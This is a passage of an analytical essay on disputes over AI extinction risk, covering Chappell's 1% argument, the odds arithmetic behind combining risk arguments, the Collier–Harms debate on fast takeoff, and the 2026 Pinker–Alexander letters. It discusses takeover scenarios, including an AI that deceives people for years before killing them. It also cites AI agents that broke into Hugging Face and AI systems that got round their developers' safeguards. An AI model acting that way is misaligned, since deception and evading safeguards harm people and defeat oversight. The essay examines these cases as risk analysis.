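Chappell's argument has modest premises and supports only a modest conclusion. If doubt about surviving superintelligence amounted to a 10% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of getting it within five years would produce a 0.1% chance of extinction by that route. Hubinger's figure for ten years is at least a hundred times as large. Chappell's argument could therefore hold even if Hubinger's 10% were refuted, and accepting it would not come close to establishing that figure. Chappell also leaves open what form the precautions should take, so a defender of a worldwide ban would need a further argument.

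A commenter called fergusq rejected the opening premise, arguing that any particular decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence and that recent progress is little reason to raise that estimate. In fergusq's view, language models can't assess which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, and the only major innovation of the past decade was the Transformer, the network design behind those models, with the rest mostly scaling. Fergusq added that excitement about early progress had misled people before. Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, and the first general-purpose digital computer took another century.

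Chappell replied that Lovelace's contemporaries should have thought rapid progress unusually likely in their own time, but still expected with 99% probability to hit an obstacle. He asked whether a list of the 50 or 100 greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before superintelligence would include the present one, and it is hard to deny that it would. If superintelligence eventually comes out of one of 100 such periods, and nothing else distinguishes them, there is a 1% chance that it comes out of the present one. This argument is rough, but the premise only requires a probability of about 1%.

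The commenter's other objection is better, because it holds even if the 1% figure is right. Effective altruists often judge a cause by how important it is, how much others neglect it, and whether effort makes a difference. The commenter, fergusq, wrote that AI companies, universities and some governments already take AI risk seriously, and that researchers cannot study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. The point about neglect is weaker than it looks, since a risk can deserve urgent investigation even when others are already investigating it. The point about studying future technology is more serious. It depends on whether researchers can learn much about later systems from present ones, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face at least gave them a real case of unwanted behaviour to study.

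### Removing one argument from several

Defenders of extinction forecasts rarely depend on a single line of argument. At least ten are in circulation, and they differ in what they assume:

| Argument | Claim | Does it need AI with goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare | Yes |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and would lose that position to something more able | Probably |
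| Loss of control through inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, who will hand most decisions over to it | No |
| Loss of control through speed | AI will change the world too fast for people to steer | No |
| Human non-alignment | AI will let some people impose futures that others would find catastrophic | No |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will help people develop other dangerous technologies, such as engineered diseases | No |
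| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the systems they train, so these could fail in disastrous ways | No |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that leave everyone worse off | No |
| Large impacts | A technology that changes society this much is likely to bring large risks | No |
| Expert opinion | Many people who know the field think the danger is real | Depends on what persuaded them |

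If Seymour were right that AI systems will never have goals in the relevant sense, he would have refuted the top argument and badly weakened the one below it, but most of the others would remain. These vary in strength, and several support disempowerment or a bad future better than they support extinction. The "large impacts" argument is a reason to look for risks but provides little evidence about their size.

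A calculation shows how much difference one refutation makes. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 99 on catastrophe, a probability of 1%, and then meets three independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Independent here means that each ratio stays the same whatever the reader thinks of the other arguments. The odds become

(1/99) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/99,

and the probability is 64/(64 + 99), or about 39%. If a critic then completely refutes one argument, its ratio drops from 4 to 1. The odds fall to 16 to 99 and the probability to about 14%. This is a large change, and the critic has earned it, but 14% is still well above the 1% where the reader began.

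The size of the reduction also depends on which argument the critic refutes. Suppose the ratios had been 16, 2 and 2, which have the same product. Refuting one of the weak arguments would leave the reader's estimate at about 24%, while refuting the strong one would leave it at about 4%. A critic who attacks a weak man, refuting only a weak argument, justifies the smaller reduction but may well claim the larger one.

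If all three arguments rest on one premise, such as that people will build AI able to overpower them, refuting that premise removes all three and returns the estimate to 1%. The 39% estimate was justified only if the premise was certain. If the premise had only an even chance of being true, and the arguments were worthless without it, the estimate should have been about 20%, halfway between 39% and 1%. Adding arguments that share a doubtful premise raises the estimate much less than simple multiplication suggests.

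The ten arguments overlap considerably, and several describe much the same takeover in different terms. Expert opinion is especially easy to count twice, because the table probably already includes the arguments that persuaded the experts. Critics do best to look for a premise that many of the arguments share, and defenders who claim many independent reasons should say which would still hold if that premise were false.

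### Prediction, steering and markets

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, attributes to them the claims that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and that these machines will inevitably kill everyone. The first claim is a straw man. The book's thesis, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, begins with "if" and concerns superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares are also campaigning for a ban, so they can hardly think such machines are inevitable.

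The reviewer's main objection is to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer says this makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition, even though a system can predict without steering. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. This is a reasonable criticism of the definition, but it doesn't address Grace's commercial reason for expecting goal-directed AI, which is that customers will pay for systems that plan and act as well as predict. A forecaster can drop the definition and keep the forecast by arguing that companies will build systems that do both.

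The reviewer responds that the planning parts of AI agents rely on traditional software that engineers write and can understand. If so, agents would be much easier to control than the forecast assumes. This is the right sort of claim, because researchers can check it and it would weaken the forecast if true. But the Hugging Face break-in casts doubt on it, because it is hard to believe that the agents' plan came from such software.

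The review also points out that people have always grown things they do not fully understand, including crops, institutions and markets. Markets both predict and steer, and they have brought prosperity. This refutes the claim that every powerful system nobody understands must be deadly. But the forecast rests on a narrower claim about systems that have goals in conflict with human ones and the ability to prevail. Markets are poor evidence about such systems because they are made of people and driven by what people will pay for.

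A related objection is that a superintelligence could not simply plan its way to control of the world, because markets, societies and ecosystems react to interference in ways that nobody can compute in advance. The reviewer says it would face the same uncertainties that limit human planners. But to win a conflict with humans, an AI would only need to cope with uncertainty better than they do. The objection is a reason to doubt that an AI would be certain to win, and so that catastrophe is nearly certain, but a dangerous AI remains quite possible.

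### Whether the case needs a sudden jump

Clara Collier, who says she too seriously worries about superintelligence, criticised the same book from a position much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's in *More Was Possible* (2025). She objects that their argument depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid leap from AI below human level to AI far above it, which they mention in two sentences of their introduction and never defend.

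Collier starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, so having a single attempt would be a very bad sign. But Collier thinks the claim holds only if current systems are so unlike the eventual superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing. If AI improves continuously, researchers can make their mistakes on weaker systems first. She adds that Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence selectively. They now argue that AI will have alien values because developers grow it through training rather than writing its goals by hand, but Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would write AI by hand.

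Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied on LessWrong that the case doesn't need a fast takeoff. In the book's story, the AI can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity, and Harms says the authors chose this deliberately to show that the argument works without an intelligence explosion. Continuous progress can also be fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, extrapolated existing trends and still arrived at an explosion. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Earlier space missions would be useful experience, but there would still be only one chance to deflect it, because a miss kills everyone. He considers current safety work relevant but insufficient.

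Harms also tried to give the strongest version of Collier's argument, in which researchers might build up their skill on weaker AI, as a video game player does on minor enemies before the final one. He granted that this would help, but researchers who had only dealt with AI that tried to take over and failed would still have no experience with AI strong enough to succeed.

Collier replied in the comments that she had been wrong to say the case required the full intelligence explosion. She said it did require some radical discontinuity between earlier systems and the first dangerous one. Her reason was that the authors had set out to prove that present methods will fail, but had shown at most that they might. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. In her view, gradual progress gives humanity a decent chance of survival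 but doesn't guarantee it.

Much of the dispute over the "one shot" comes from a difference in what counts as a shot. Harms counts attempts on systems that could take over the world, where a fatal failure rules out a second attempt, while Collier counts attempts on systems similar enough to be instructive. The disagreement depends on how well lessons from the weaker systems carry over. Harms says it is hard to judge whether the first dangerous AI will closely resemble current models. If it is, then the book doesn't establish near certainty, as Collier argues, but gradual progress doesn't remove the danger either, as Harms argues.

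Another defender argued in the comments that AI systems have repeatedly got round safeguards their developers trusted, so there is little reason to expect the next ones to hold. Collier found this more compelling than the book's argument, though she noted that supervision has also often worked. A critic who had answered only the book would not have addressed this argument.

### Marcus on extinction by 2030

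In a post published on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, Marcus mainly disputes a date and a scenario. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world now or will soon, but he says superintelligence will presumably exist eventually. In a companion post quoted by Talking Points Memo, he said he disagreed with Coxon about timing but found Coxon's account of the companies disconcerting and plausible.

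How much this reply lowers a forecast depends on the forecast's deadline. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of extinction, with 2 of those points before 2030. If Marcus convinces them that extinction won't happen before 2030, their estimate should fall to about 18%. Alexander's estimate has no end date, so the reply barely affects it. But Coxon chose the end of the decade himself, and Anderson Cooper's viewers heard him say that humanity might not be here in five years, so Marcus is entitled to answer that claim.

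Marcus's other challenge applies more broadly. He asks how a superintelligence, even one with a motive to attack, would manage to kill every last human, and says he has never seen anyone from that world deal with this well. Coxon hadn't set out an argument, so Marcus turned to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he considers the best attempt, and found the relevant part unconvincing. Some forecasters already concede part of the point. Greenblatt, for example, guesses that a takeover would probably stop short of literal extinction. But a forecast of disempowerment doesn't depend on everyone dying.

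Marcus had made a fuller case a year earlier, in a *Times Literary Supplement* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He introduced the review in a blog post, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, with the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Marcus agreed that rogue AI is possible, that nobody has solved alignment, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He took the book's case to rest on three premises: superintelligence will inevitably come, any AI smarter than humans will inevitably seek to eliminate them, and the only way to stop the threat is to refuse to build it. He found the last two much shakier than the authors did.

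Mowshowitz restated the premises and dropped most of the claims of inevitability. In his version, superintelligence could come soon, it will pursue some goal in ways unlikely to leave humans alive if people build it with current techniques, and once it exists, a mistake will be too late to correct. The change matters most to the second premise. Marcus had objected that existing AI shows no malice, but in the restated version an AI could kill people through indifference, as builders destroy an anthill. Marcus also thought an AI victory in a conflict was possible but not inevitable. Mowshowitz disagreed, and added that a large chance of an AI victory would be reason enough not to build superintelligence.

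That addition is correct as far as it goes, and it shows that little of the practical disagreement depends on the word "inevitably". But it also makes the claim considerably weaker. The restated premises still contain "unlikely" and "too late", and neither is strong enough to support the book's title, taken literally.

### What a critic gains by refuting certainty

Critics can fairly target the best-known text. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller, and a politician is more likely to have read it than Chappell's post. A critic who answers the book is answering a case that real people believe, and this is not a fallacy unless the critic presents it as the only case. The Argument's reviewer thought the only question that matters for a book with this central claim is whether the claim is correct.

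Showing that AI catastrophe is not nearly certain is a real result. Lawfare's review calls the claim of near certainty unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These open questions rule out near certainty, but one would also expect them if the risk were 20%.

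Collier gives the best reason to care about the difference. She says Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She thinks this proposal follows from specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Someone who expects several competing AIs to grow more capable over years, with chances to catch them misbehaving, might put more effort into monitoring and alignment research. So refuting the strong version may leave people worried but still change what they should do.

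A bad argument from leading advocates can also count slightly against the arguments they didn't make. If people who have worked on a question for 20 years cannot defend their conclusion in a whole book, perhaps no good defence exists. The inference is weak here because they wrote the book for a general audience. Collier herself sends readers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts, where she thinks the argument is at least coherent.

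### Clarification and retreat

Critics also complain, legitimately, that when they refute a bold claim such as "everyone dies", defenders say the real claim was only that "there is a risk worth taking seriously", and a week later the bold claim is back in the headlines. This is usually called motte-and-bailey, after a type of castle whose inhabitants lived in a courtyard and withdrew to a tower when attacked.

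One commenter on Harms's reply thought it was useful both to shout the book's title and to point out that, as a prediction, it is a massive oversimplification. He thought it was right to keep shouting it anyway. Mowshowitz, who defends a milder practice, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident but says that eye-catching claims open a discussion in which others can reject the full claim and endorse a related one.

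Different people can honestly make different claims. Alexander's 20% estimate isn't a retreat by Yudkowsky, because Alexander never gave a different one. But a critic who refutes the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain has refuted Yudkowsky, even if most safety researchers are less certain. A defender should concede that before turning to the less certain forecasts.

One can tell a clarification from a retreat by comparing what a speaker said before the challenge with what they say after it. A speaker who retreats does so without withdrawing the bold claim. Yudkowsky and Soares included the words about current techniques in their thesis from the start, so pointing them out to a critic is a clarification. Collier did change her claim about the intelligence explosion, but this was a correction, because she said she had changed it, explained which version she still held, and kept to that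 version when others pressed her.

A change in the meaning of a word is harder to spot. Harms wrote that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, which makes the title almost true by definition. Collier objected that a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to take over, since doing so might require slow biological experiments that no amount of thinking can replace. The proposed ban covers every attempt to build superintelligence, including attempts that would produce a friendly one or a misaligned one too weak to take over, so defending the ban requires an argument about superintelligence in general.

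Critics also retreat to weaker claims when challenged. The headline in the Los Angeles Times begins with a flat "No", and the columnist relies on researchers at Rand, a policy research organisation, who studied extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that anyone trying to cause extinction would face significant constraints, but wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out". If challenged, the columnist could fall back on the headline's qualification, "on their own".

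The best check on a weakened forecast is often whether it still supports the recommended action. Someone who moves from near certainty of catastrophe to an unacceptably high chance of it, and still wants the eight-chip limit, has to show that the lower figure justifies the limit. Harms at least tries to, arguing that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so few people would notice the rule, and that governments could track the chips while leaving almost everyone's privacy intact. Collier had written that such policies would tank the global economy. Harms replied that people would miss out on some growth and Nvidia's shares would fall, but nobody would become poorer than they are now.

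## The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes about language and human progress, has argued since 2018 against forecasts of human extinction from AI. In the autumn of 2026, he and Scott Alexander continued the argument in open letters. Each had years of the other's published remarks to draw on, so each could answer his opponent's best claim, answer a weaker one, or attack his opponent's record.

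### Pinker's objections in 2018

The chapter on existential threats in Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* contains most of what he has since said on the subject. He argues that forecasters confuse intelligence with motivation, and so assume that a clever machine would want power. He also denies that intelligence is a boundless ability to solve any problem. He thinks it absurd that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would misread a simple instruction. And he expects engineers to develop AI like other technologies, in small steps, testing and repairing it as they go.

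These objections all deny a premise of the basic case, but the chapter also objects to publicising such dangers. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that people should therefore focus on themselves and those they love. He complains that few writers on risk consider the psychological effects of a "drumbeat of doom". *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's* chapter, posted on LessWrong, replies that some of them have, and that its author's own book gives readers reasons for hope. The survey is also weak evidence that publicising dangers causes harm, since gloomy people may both expect collapse and turn inward. Like the Distraction Argument, the complaint concerns how people talk about the danger, not how large it is.

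Some of Pinker's early critics attacked his honesty. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) describes an article in which Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, urges readers to search the book for errors that Pinker might have deliberately concealed. Such errors would be a reason to check his citations, but not to doubt his argument about intelligence and motivation.

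### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply. They debated whether larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence.

Pinker thought the question was probably ill-conceived, because he found the idea of general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. By this definition, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expected "just better and better gadgets" where others expected a superintelligence.

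Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but he gave an example: an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If sped-up versions of other geniuses joined it and they could all work together, humans would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what the AIs produced. The example answers Pinker's strongest claim, because if even one possible machine would plainly count as superintelligent, the term has a meaning. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate engineering question.

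Pinker answered that Einstein was not a genius about quantum physics or world government, so speeding him up might not produce anything worth calling superintelligence. That is a weak reply, because the example also includes sped-up versions of many other people. He then argued that speed helps little when the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. If the number of candidate theories doubles with each extra bit needed to state one, a blind search sped up a thousandfold (about 2¹⁰) could cover theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because he had assumed an AI that was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the search, and then sped it up. Einstein needed about ten years to get from special to general relativity, which would take less than four days at a thousand times the speed.

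Pinker made a stronger point when he said that science has to wait for experiments. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only halves the total. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the project finishes about ten times faster. Aaronson had allowed for some of this by letting his AI Einstein wait for human physicists to run experiments. The wait for experiments limits how much faster than humans an AI could do science, which matters for forecasts that require new weapons within weeks. But a tenfold speed-up in every science would still be a very large change.

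Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected silly mistakes made by GPT-3, and Alexander expected later models to stop making them. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", mainly because he thought such systems had no model of the world. In the same essay he admitted that his intuitions about what large neural networks could do had already proved wrong.

Pinker used some of his evidence to argue that people don't acquire language the way GPT-3 does. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. He treated what machines can achieve as a separate question, since an aeroplane can outdo a bird without working like one.

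### The challenge and the open letter

On 20 September 2026, Alexander complained on X that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous for long enough, and offered to debate him anywhere at any time. According to the podcaster Liron Shapira, the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that debates with an audience vote reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that their results depend on who happens to attend. He added that if Alexander wanted to bet, they should bet on verifiable predictions.

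They also disagreed about whether Pinker had attacked people or ideas. Alexander accused him of saying, or helping to spread, claims that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because they live unconventionally. Pinker denied ever having criticised Alexander, and said he was calling only the scenarios preposterous. But Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he had accused the AI-risk community of a "bad epistemic habit" of building long chains of reasoning out of dubious assumptions. He said the community shared this habit, and some of its members, with the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Alexander belongs to the group whose reasoning Pinker was criticising, so he had some reason to feel included. However, Pinker named no one in the passage, and readers can check whether his criticism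 is true.

Alexander called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable and said he would attack Pinker's honour directly after answering his arguments. He had earlier given different advice, however, according to a page of quotations titled *Steven Pinker*. He told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect did not matter, and that they should treat him as a black box that produces arguments for them to evaluate. By that rule, Pinker's manners and Alexander's anger about them have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

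According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relayed a report by The Decoder, Pinker also conceded in his letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it.

### Whether a capable machine would want power

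One of Pinker's objections in the letter concerns stories such as the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He says they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He had argued in 2022 that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and that somebody has to build it into a system from outside. Natural selection gave humans a desire for power and status, but nothing similar has shaped software, so he saw no reason to imagine that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

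Most forecasters accept that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which they call the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that intelligence won't make a machine kind. They also argue that almost any large-scale goal gives a system reason to gather resources and prevent interference, a point from Grace's outline that they call instrumental convergence. On this view, an AI could seek power without wanting to dominate, just as someone who only wants to run a hospital still needs a budget.

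A commenter in the forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quoted the alpha-male line and said that Pinker hadn't understood the argument he was answering. Another asked for a specific mistake. Pinker's mistake is that he refutes one reason for expecting machines to seek power but doesn't address the main one. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear AI have long said it could kill everyone without malice. Pinker's objection therefore answers a weaker claim than the one Alexander needs. It doesn't answer Aaronson's claim either. In Aaronson's example, sped-up geniuses become the dominant intellectual force on earth simply because they think better, and humans could lose control of the future that way without any machine wanting them to.

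Pinker could make a stronger objection from the same starting point. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems whose goals are lasting and ambitious enough to make power useful. If engineers must put goals into a system, they might give it limited goals that end when the task does. The forecaster would then have to show that training produces larger goals by accident, or that customers will demand them. Researchers can investigate the first claim, and what customers buy will show whether the second is true.

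### One goal and no common sense

Pinker has also ridiculed the idea that someone will give a powerful AI a single goal, such as curing cancer, and that it will cause a catastrophe by pursuing the goal too literally. He counts balancing several goals as part of intelligence, so in his view a machine that turned people into paperclips would lack the intelligence that is supposed to make it dangerous.

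This is a good answer to the paperclip story if the story is about an AI misunderstanding what people want. Pinker didn't invent the story, and forecasters still use it, but it is a poor version of their case. The problem in Grace's outline is giving an AI the right goals. An AI with the wrong goals may still understand what people want, just as a fraudster usually understands what his victim wants.

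Having several goals doesn't remove the difficulty either. An AI that sensibly balances ten goals will still give no weight to human survival if that isn't one of them. Pinker's argument is reassuring only if human welfare is among the goals and carries enough weight that the AI won't sacrifice it when the others conflict with it. The forecasters began by asking whether training reliably achieves that.

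### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

In 2022 Pinker expected people to deal with each danger from AI with its own combination of policies and technical fixes, as they do with falls, fires and drownings. He listed mass unemployment, deception and the unfair sorting of people by algorithms. By 2026 his list had changed, and IT之家 reports that he now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

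In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) defends a similar view. He compares the more alarming AI tests to crash tests on cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed, and says the results don't show that the finished product is unsafe. He adds that the risks of a new technology usually become visible quickly. The comparison fits tests in which researchers deliberately remove safeguards, but it fits the July break-in less well because the agents damaged a real company outside the test. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

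The strongest reply to Pinker is the one Max Harms gave Clara Collier, that some failures allow no second attempt. Fire codes improved because cities burned and people rebuilt them. Pinker's comparison with fires and drownings assumes, as Collier does, that lessons from smaller failures will carry over to larger ones. That assumption is also harder to defend now that he concedes AI companies have been more reckless than he expected, because safety engineering works when companies test products before releasing them. He can still say that companies should be forced to be careful, but that is a hope about future regulation, whereas in 2018 he treated careful testing as what engineers normally do.

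### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Alexander replied on 6 October and addressed Pinker's four arguments in order. The first is that forecasters treat intelligence as a single quantity, running from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

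In his main reply, Alexander assumes only that GPT models will keep getting smarter, in the way that GPT-6 is plainly smarter than GPT-3. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says Pinker has given no compelling reason why it should do so just before AI overtakes humans. He also accepts that current AI is better than humans at many things and worse at others, but argues that if it keeps improving, it should eventually overtake them even at the things it does relatively badly.

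Alexander then defended the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. Human abilities correlate with one another, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cited studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

Pinker had addressed *g* four years earlier, accepting it as a meaningful variable but comparing it to horsepower, which doesn't explain how a car moves. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania had also suggested to him that arguments over *g* might have led people to picture intelligence as a single scale running across species and on to machines. The horsepower comparison supports Alexander's short-term forecast, since someone who knows only that engines are becoming more powerful can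 correctly predict faster cars. But it also supports Pinker, because predicting how far the trend will go requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Doubling a car's horsepower, for example, raises its top speed by only about a quarter, as the power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of speed. The 80% figure describes existing models on existing tests, and doesn't show whether the next tenfold increase in computing will matter as much as the last.

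Alexander also cited *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans. The paper argues that size is not a single quantity, since one person may be tall and thin and another short and fat, a snake is long but low, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it. It concludes that talk of machines being simply "bigger" than people is naive. Alexander's point is that most words are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones, so people can argue over which of two men is bigger but not over whether a cruise ship is bigger than a man.

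The joke shows that two things can be compared even without a single measure. A cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger whatever weight each dimension gets. Similarly, a machine could be better than people at nearly everything even if intelligence isn't one thing. But cruise ships already exist and superintelligent machines don't, so the joke can't show that such a machine is coming. It also doesn't address Pinker's point about observation and experiment. It answers only the weaker half of his objection, and Alexander's argument from continued improvement has to answer the rest.

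### The use of Pinker's record

Part of Alexander's reply covers Pinker's earlier statements about language models. He says Pinker began doubting further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022, Marcus found that the models of the day couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that later models would manage this and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that AI systems couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander also accepts OpenAI's claim that one of its unreleased models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

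The record supports Alexander on the main point. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), an audio version of one of his posts, Alexander predicted that developers would soon fix the flaws in DALL-E, an image generator, because they had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in GPT. Pinker wrote the same year that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show that it could. Four years later, Singal described programmers who mostly supervise AI agents that write the code.

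But Alexander overstates the case when he says that Pinker seems to have found it implausible at each stage that AI would become more intelligent. In 2022, Pinker expected better gadgets but doubted that they would stop making a particular kind of mistake or that they were on the way to general intelligence. Doubting exponential improvement is also different from doubting any improvement. Pinker had conceded the general point ten days before Alexander's reply.

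Pinker was wrong about GPT-4, which is a reason to give less weight to his intuitions about what AI can't do. It has no bearing on his arguments about motives or safety engineering, because he didn't derive them from those intuitions. The same reasoning applies to his opponents. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson as saying that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought the idea that enough computing power would simply bring human-level AI was one of the stupidest he had ever heard. Nobody thinks this failure refutes the argument about a sped-up Einstein.

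### Pinker's use of AI 2027

Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on 23 November. It discusses intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality, and opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario's "race" ending, an AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, and it cures most diseases and ends poverty. When humans get in its way, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

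Alexander put his name to the scenario, so quoting it is fair. But the scenario has another ending, in which developers slow down and humanity survives. It is also far more specific than anything Alexander has to defend. Someone could show that the drones would never find the submarines without much affecting his 20% estimate for extinction. His October letter relied on continued improvement in AI, not on a particular story about weapons. So the passage is a real but weaker version of his view, much as Pinker's remarks from 2019 to 2023 are a weaker version of Pinker's.

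Pinker's account of the dates will also mislead a hurried reader into thinking that Alexander expected extinction in 2027. Pinker says that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and acknowledges that Alexander gives no dates. He then adds that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, "about six weeks from now". In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Pinker does mention that the forecasters' median dates were later.

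The passage is also an awkward choice for someone who thinks dangerous machines would have to lack common sense, because the AI in the race ending understands people well enough to deceive them for years. It doesn't misread anyone's instructions, though such an AI might be impossible to build, or people might catch it.

### What remains in dispute, and whether they should have met

By the end of 2026, Pinker and Alexander agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both think language models have become far more capable than Pinker expected, and both worry about how AI companies behave. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development. Pinker wants independent oversight and human control. He also considers unconstrained agents a serious danger, and an agent that does something its makers would forbid is a minor case of misalignment.

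They still disagree about how far such cases can grow. Alexander expects AI to surpass humans at nearly everything and sees a substantial chance that the first systems too strong to stop will aim to eliminate humanity. Pinker expects powerful but limited tools whose faults people can find and correct. The main question is whether people will discover a dangerous system's goals while they can still act. They also disagree about whether talking about extinction makes anyone safer.

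A live debate probably wouldn't have settled their disagreement. Alexander agreed with Pinker that such events are bad for finding the truth, and said he had wanted one for the satisfaction of reading Pinker's own words to him on stage and asking, "Really?" Writing letters gave both men room to cite evidence, which they would not have had on stage. It also let each choose which of the other's claims to answer, and Pinker's second letter came 48 days after Alexander's reply. In person, someone could have immediately asked Pinker whether a machine might understand an instruction and not care about it, or asked Alexander what would convince him that progress was levelling off.

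Those questions need a quick follow-up, but not an audience or a vote. The 2022 exchange had short turns on a single page, and Aaronson pointed out the change of assumption about Einstein in the first comment below it. Pinker suggested betting on verifiable predictions, as Marcus and Alexander had already done with bets about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Aaronson was struck that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.

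## Whether debate changes minds about extinction risk

Pinker and Alexander ended their exchange about as far apart on extinction as they began, but open letters between two people are weak evidence of whether debate changes minds. Since 2022, researchers have paid forecasters to argue about extinction for months, asked AI experts what they have read, and catalogued the disagreements in hundreds of interviews. So far, well-informed people have not converged after hearing each other out, so an outsider cannot simply adopt a number they agree on and has to consider why they still disagree.

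### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the specialists were meant to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, while prizes for accurate answers were meant to push the two groups towards good joint estimates.

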